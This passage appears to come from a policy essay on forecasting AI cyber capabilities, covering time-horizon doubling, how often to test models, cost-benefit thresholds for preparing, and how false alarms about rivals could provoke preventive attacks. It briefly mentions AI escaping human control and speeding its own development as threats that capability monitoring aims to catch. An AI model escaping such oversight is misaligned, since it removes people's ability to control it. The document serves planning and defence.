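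A forecast should state a range and the result that would prove it wrong. In mid-2026, AISI put the 80 percent cyber time horizon of the best models at roughly two hours under its usual token cap. Doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months would raise that to 3.4 to 4.8 hours around the end of 2026 and 6 to 12 hours by mid-2027. A planner could decide in advance to redo the forecast if a test at the end of 2026 shows more than five hours. Because the faster trend had already proved too low by a factor of about three, a cautious planner might extend the top of the mid-2027 range to 35 hours. But the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, so checking the extended range would require longer tasks.

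RAND's researchers also recommend triggers of this kind, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Yet they warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, since AI has already passed many remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger commits planners to a review without fixing the response in advance.

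### How often to test

The time between tests limits how far a model can improve unnoticed, even when growth is perfectly smooth:

| Time between tests | Growth at an 8-month doubling time | Growth at a 4.7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |

With yearly tests, a planner could be relying on a time horizon that is nearly six times too short just before the next result. To keep the growth between tests below a factor $g$, the interval must be no longer than

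$$t = d \log_2 g$$

where $d$ is the doubling time. Keeping the growth below 1.5 times means testing every 4.7 months at the slower rate and every 2.7 months at the faster one. In research, where AI may speed up its own development, the doubling time could shrink as well.

Frequent tests also help when a skill improves suddenly. If the jump can come at any time, a yearly test will detect it six months late on average, and a quarterly test six weeks late. Downloadable models have recently taken about six months to catch up with the frontier, so they could already have the skill by the time a yearly test detects it in frontier models.

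Annual publications have the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, projected that if the trend held, AI would complete software tasks of several hours with 80 percent reliability by 2027. Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March, already had a time horizon of about four hours at that reliability. RAND's table of indicators, also from early 2026, describes models as having "limited ability to execute complex operational tasks autonomously", but a few months later Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack.

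Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* that they began publishing shorter updates because significant changes can happen within months, sometimes weeks. RAND's researchers say that if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s, annual assessments "will be too slow to inform decisions". They suggest tracking several indicators in real time, including time horizons and scores on private benchmarks, and combining them because each is imperfect.

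### False alarms and missed jumps

More tests produce more warnings, and some of them will be wrong. Whether to act on one depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. If preparing costs $C$, and would prevent a loss of $L$ should the ability arrive, then preparing is worthwhile on average when the chance of arrival $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If being unprepared would cause a loss 20 times the cost of preparing, a 5 percent chance that the ability will appear is enough to justify preparing. Ten model generations without the ability are compatible with any chance from zero to 26 percent, so they can't show whether it is above or below 5 percent. A planner with only that record will have to decide mostly on costs.

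Failing to forecast a jump in capability could leave networks open to an attack that nobody prepared for. RAND's researchers think being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be substantially worse than building ways to test for it too early. But they also set out the case against too much caution. Money spent on speculative threats isn't available for present ones, and hasty rules could favor large companies and hold back defensive uses of AI. The argument that disasters are worse than precautions, they note, can justify almost any spending if taken far enough.

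Preparing is an easier choice when it would be useful anyway. Fixing weak software also protects against human attackers, and AI can help. CSIS describes a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches.

A warning is useful, however, only if someone can act on it in time. Two months may be enough to patch important systems, but not to redesign a weapon that takes ten years to build. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, respondents named speed of response as the biggest gap in defending against AI threats. They also said that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a sign that AI was escaping human control.

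The worst false alarms are about a rival's abilities. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) debate how competition over AGI could lead to war. James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, so fear that a rival is about to gain this ability could lead to a preventive attack even if the ability isn't real. Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period when states can't tell how far their rivals have come.

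A mistaken attack on a rival's data centers could do as much harm as the attack was meant to prevent. Under the inequality above, an attack would then require near certainty about the threat, which no test result in this field can provide. A 5 percent chance that a rival will soon be able to break into military networks could justify repairing those networks, but not attacking the rival.
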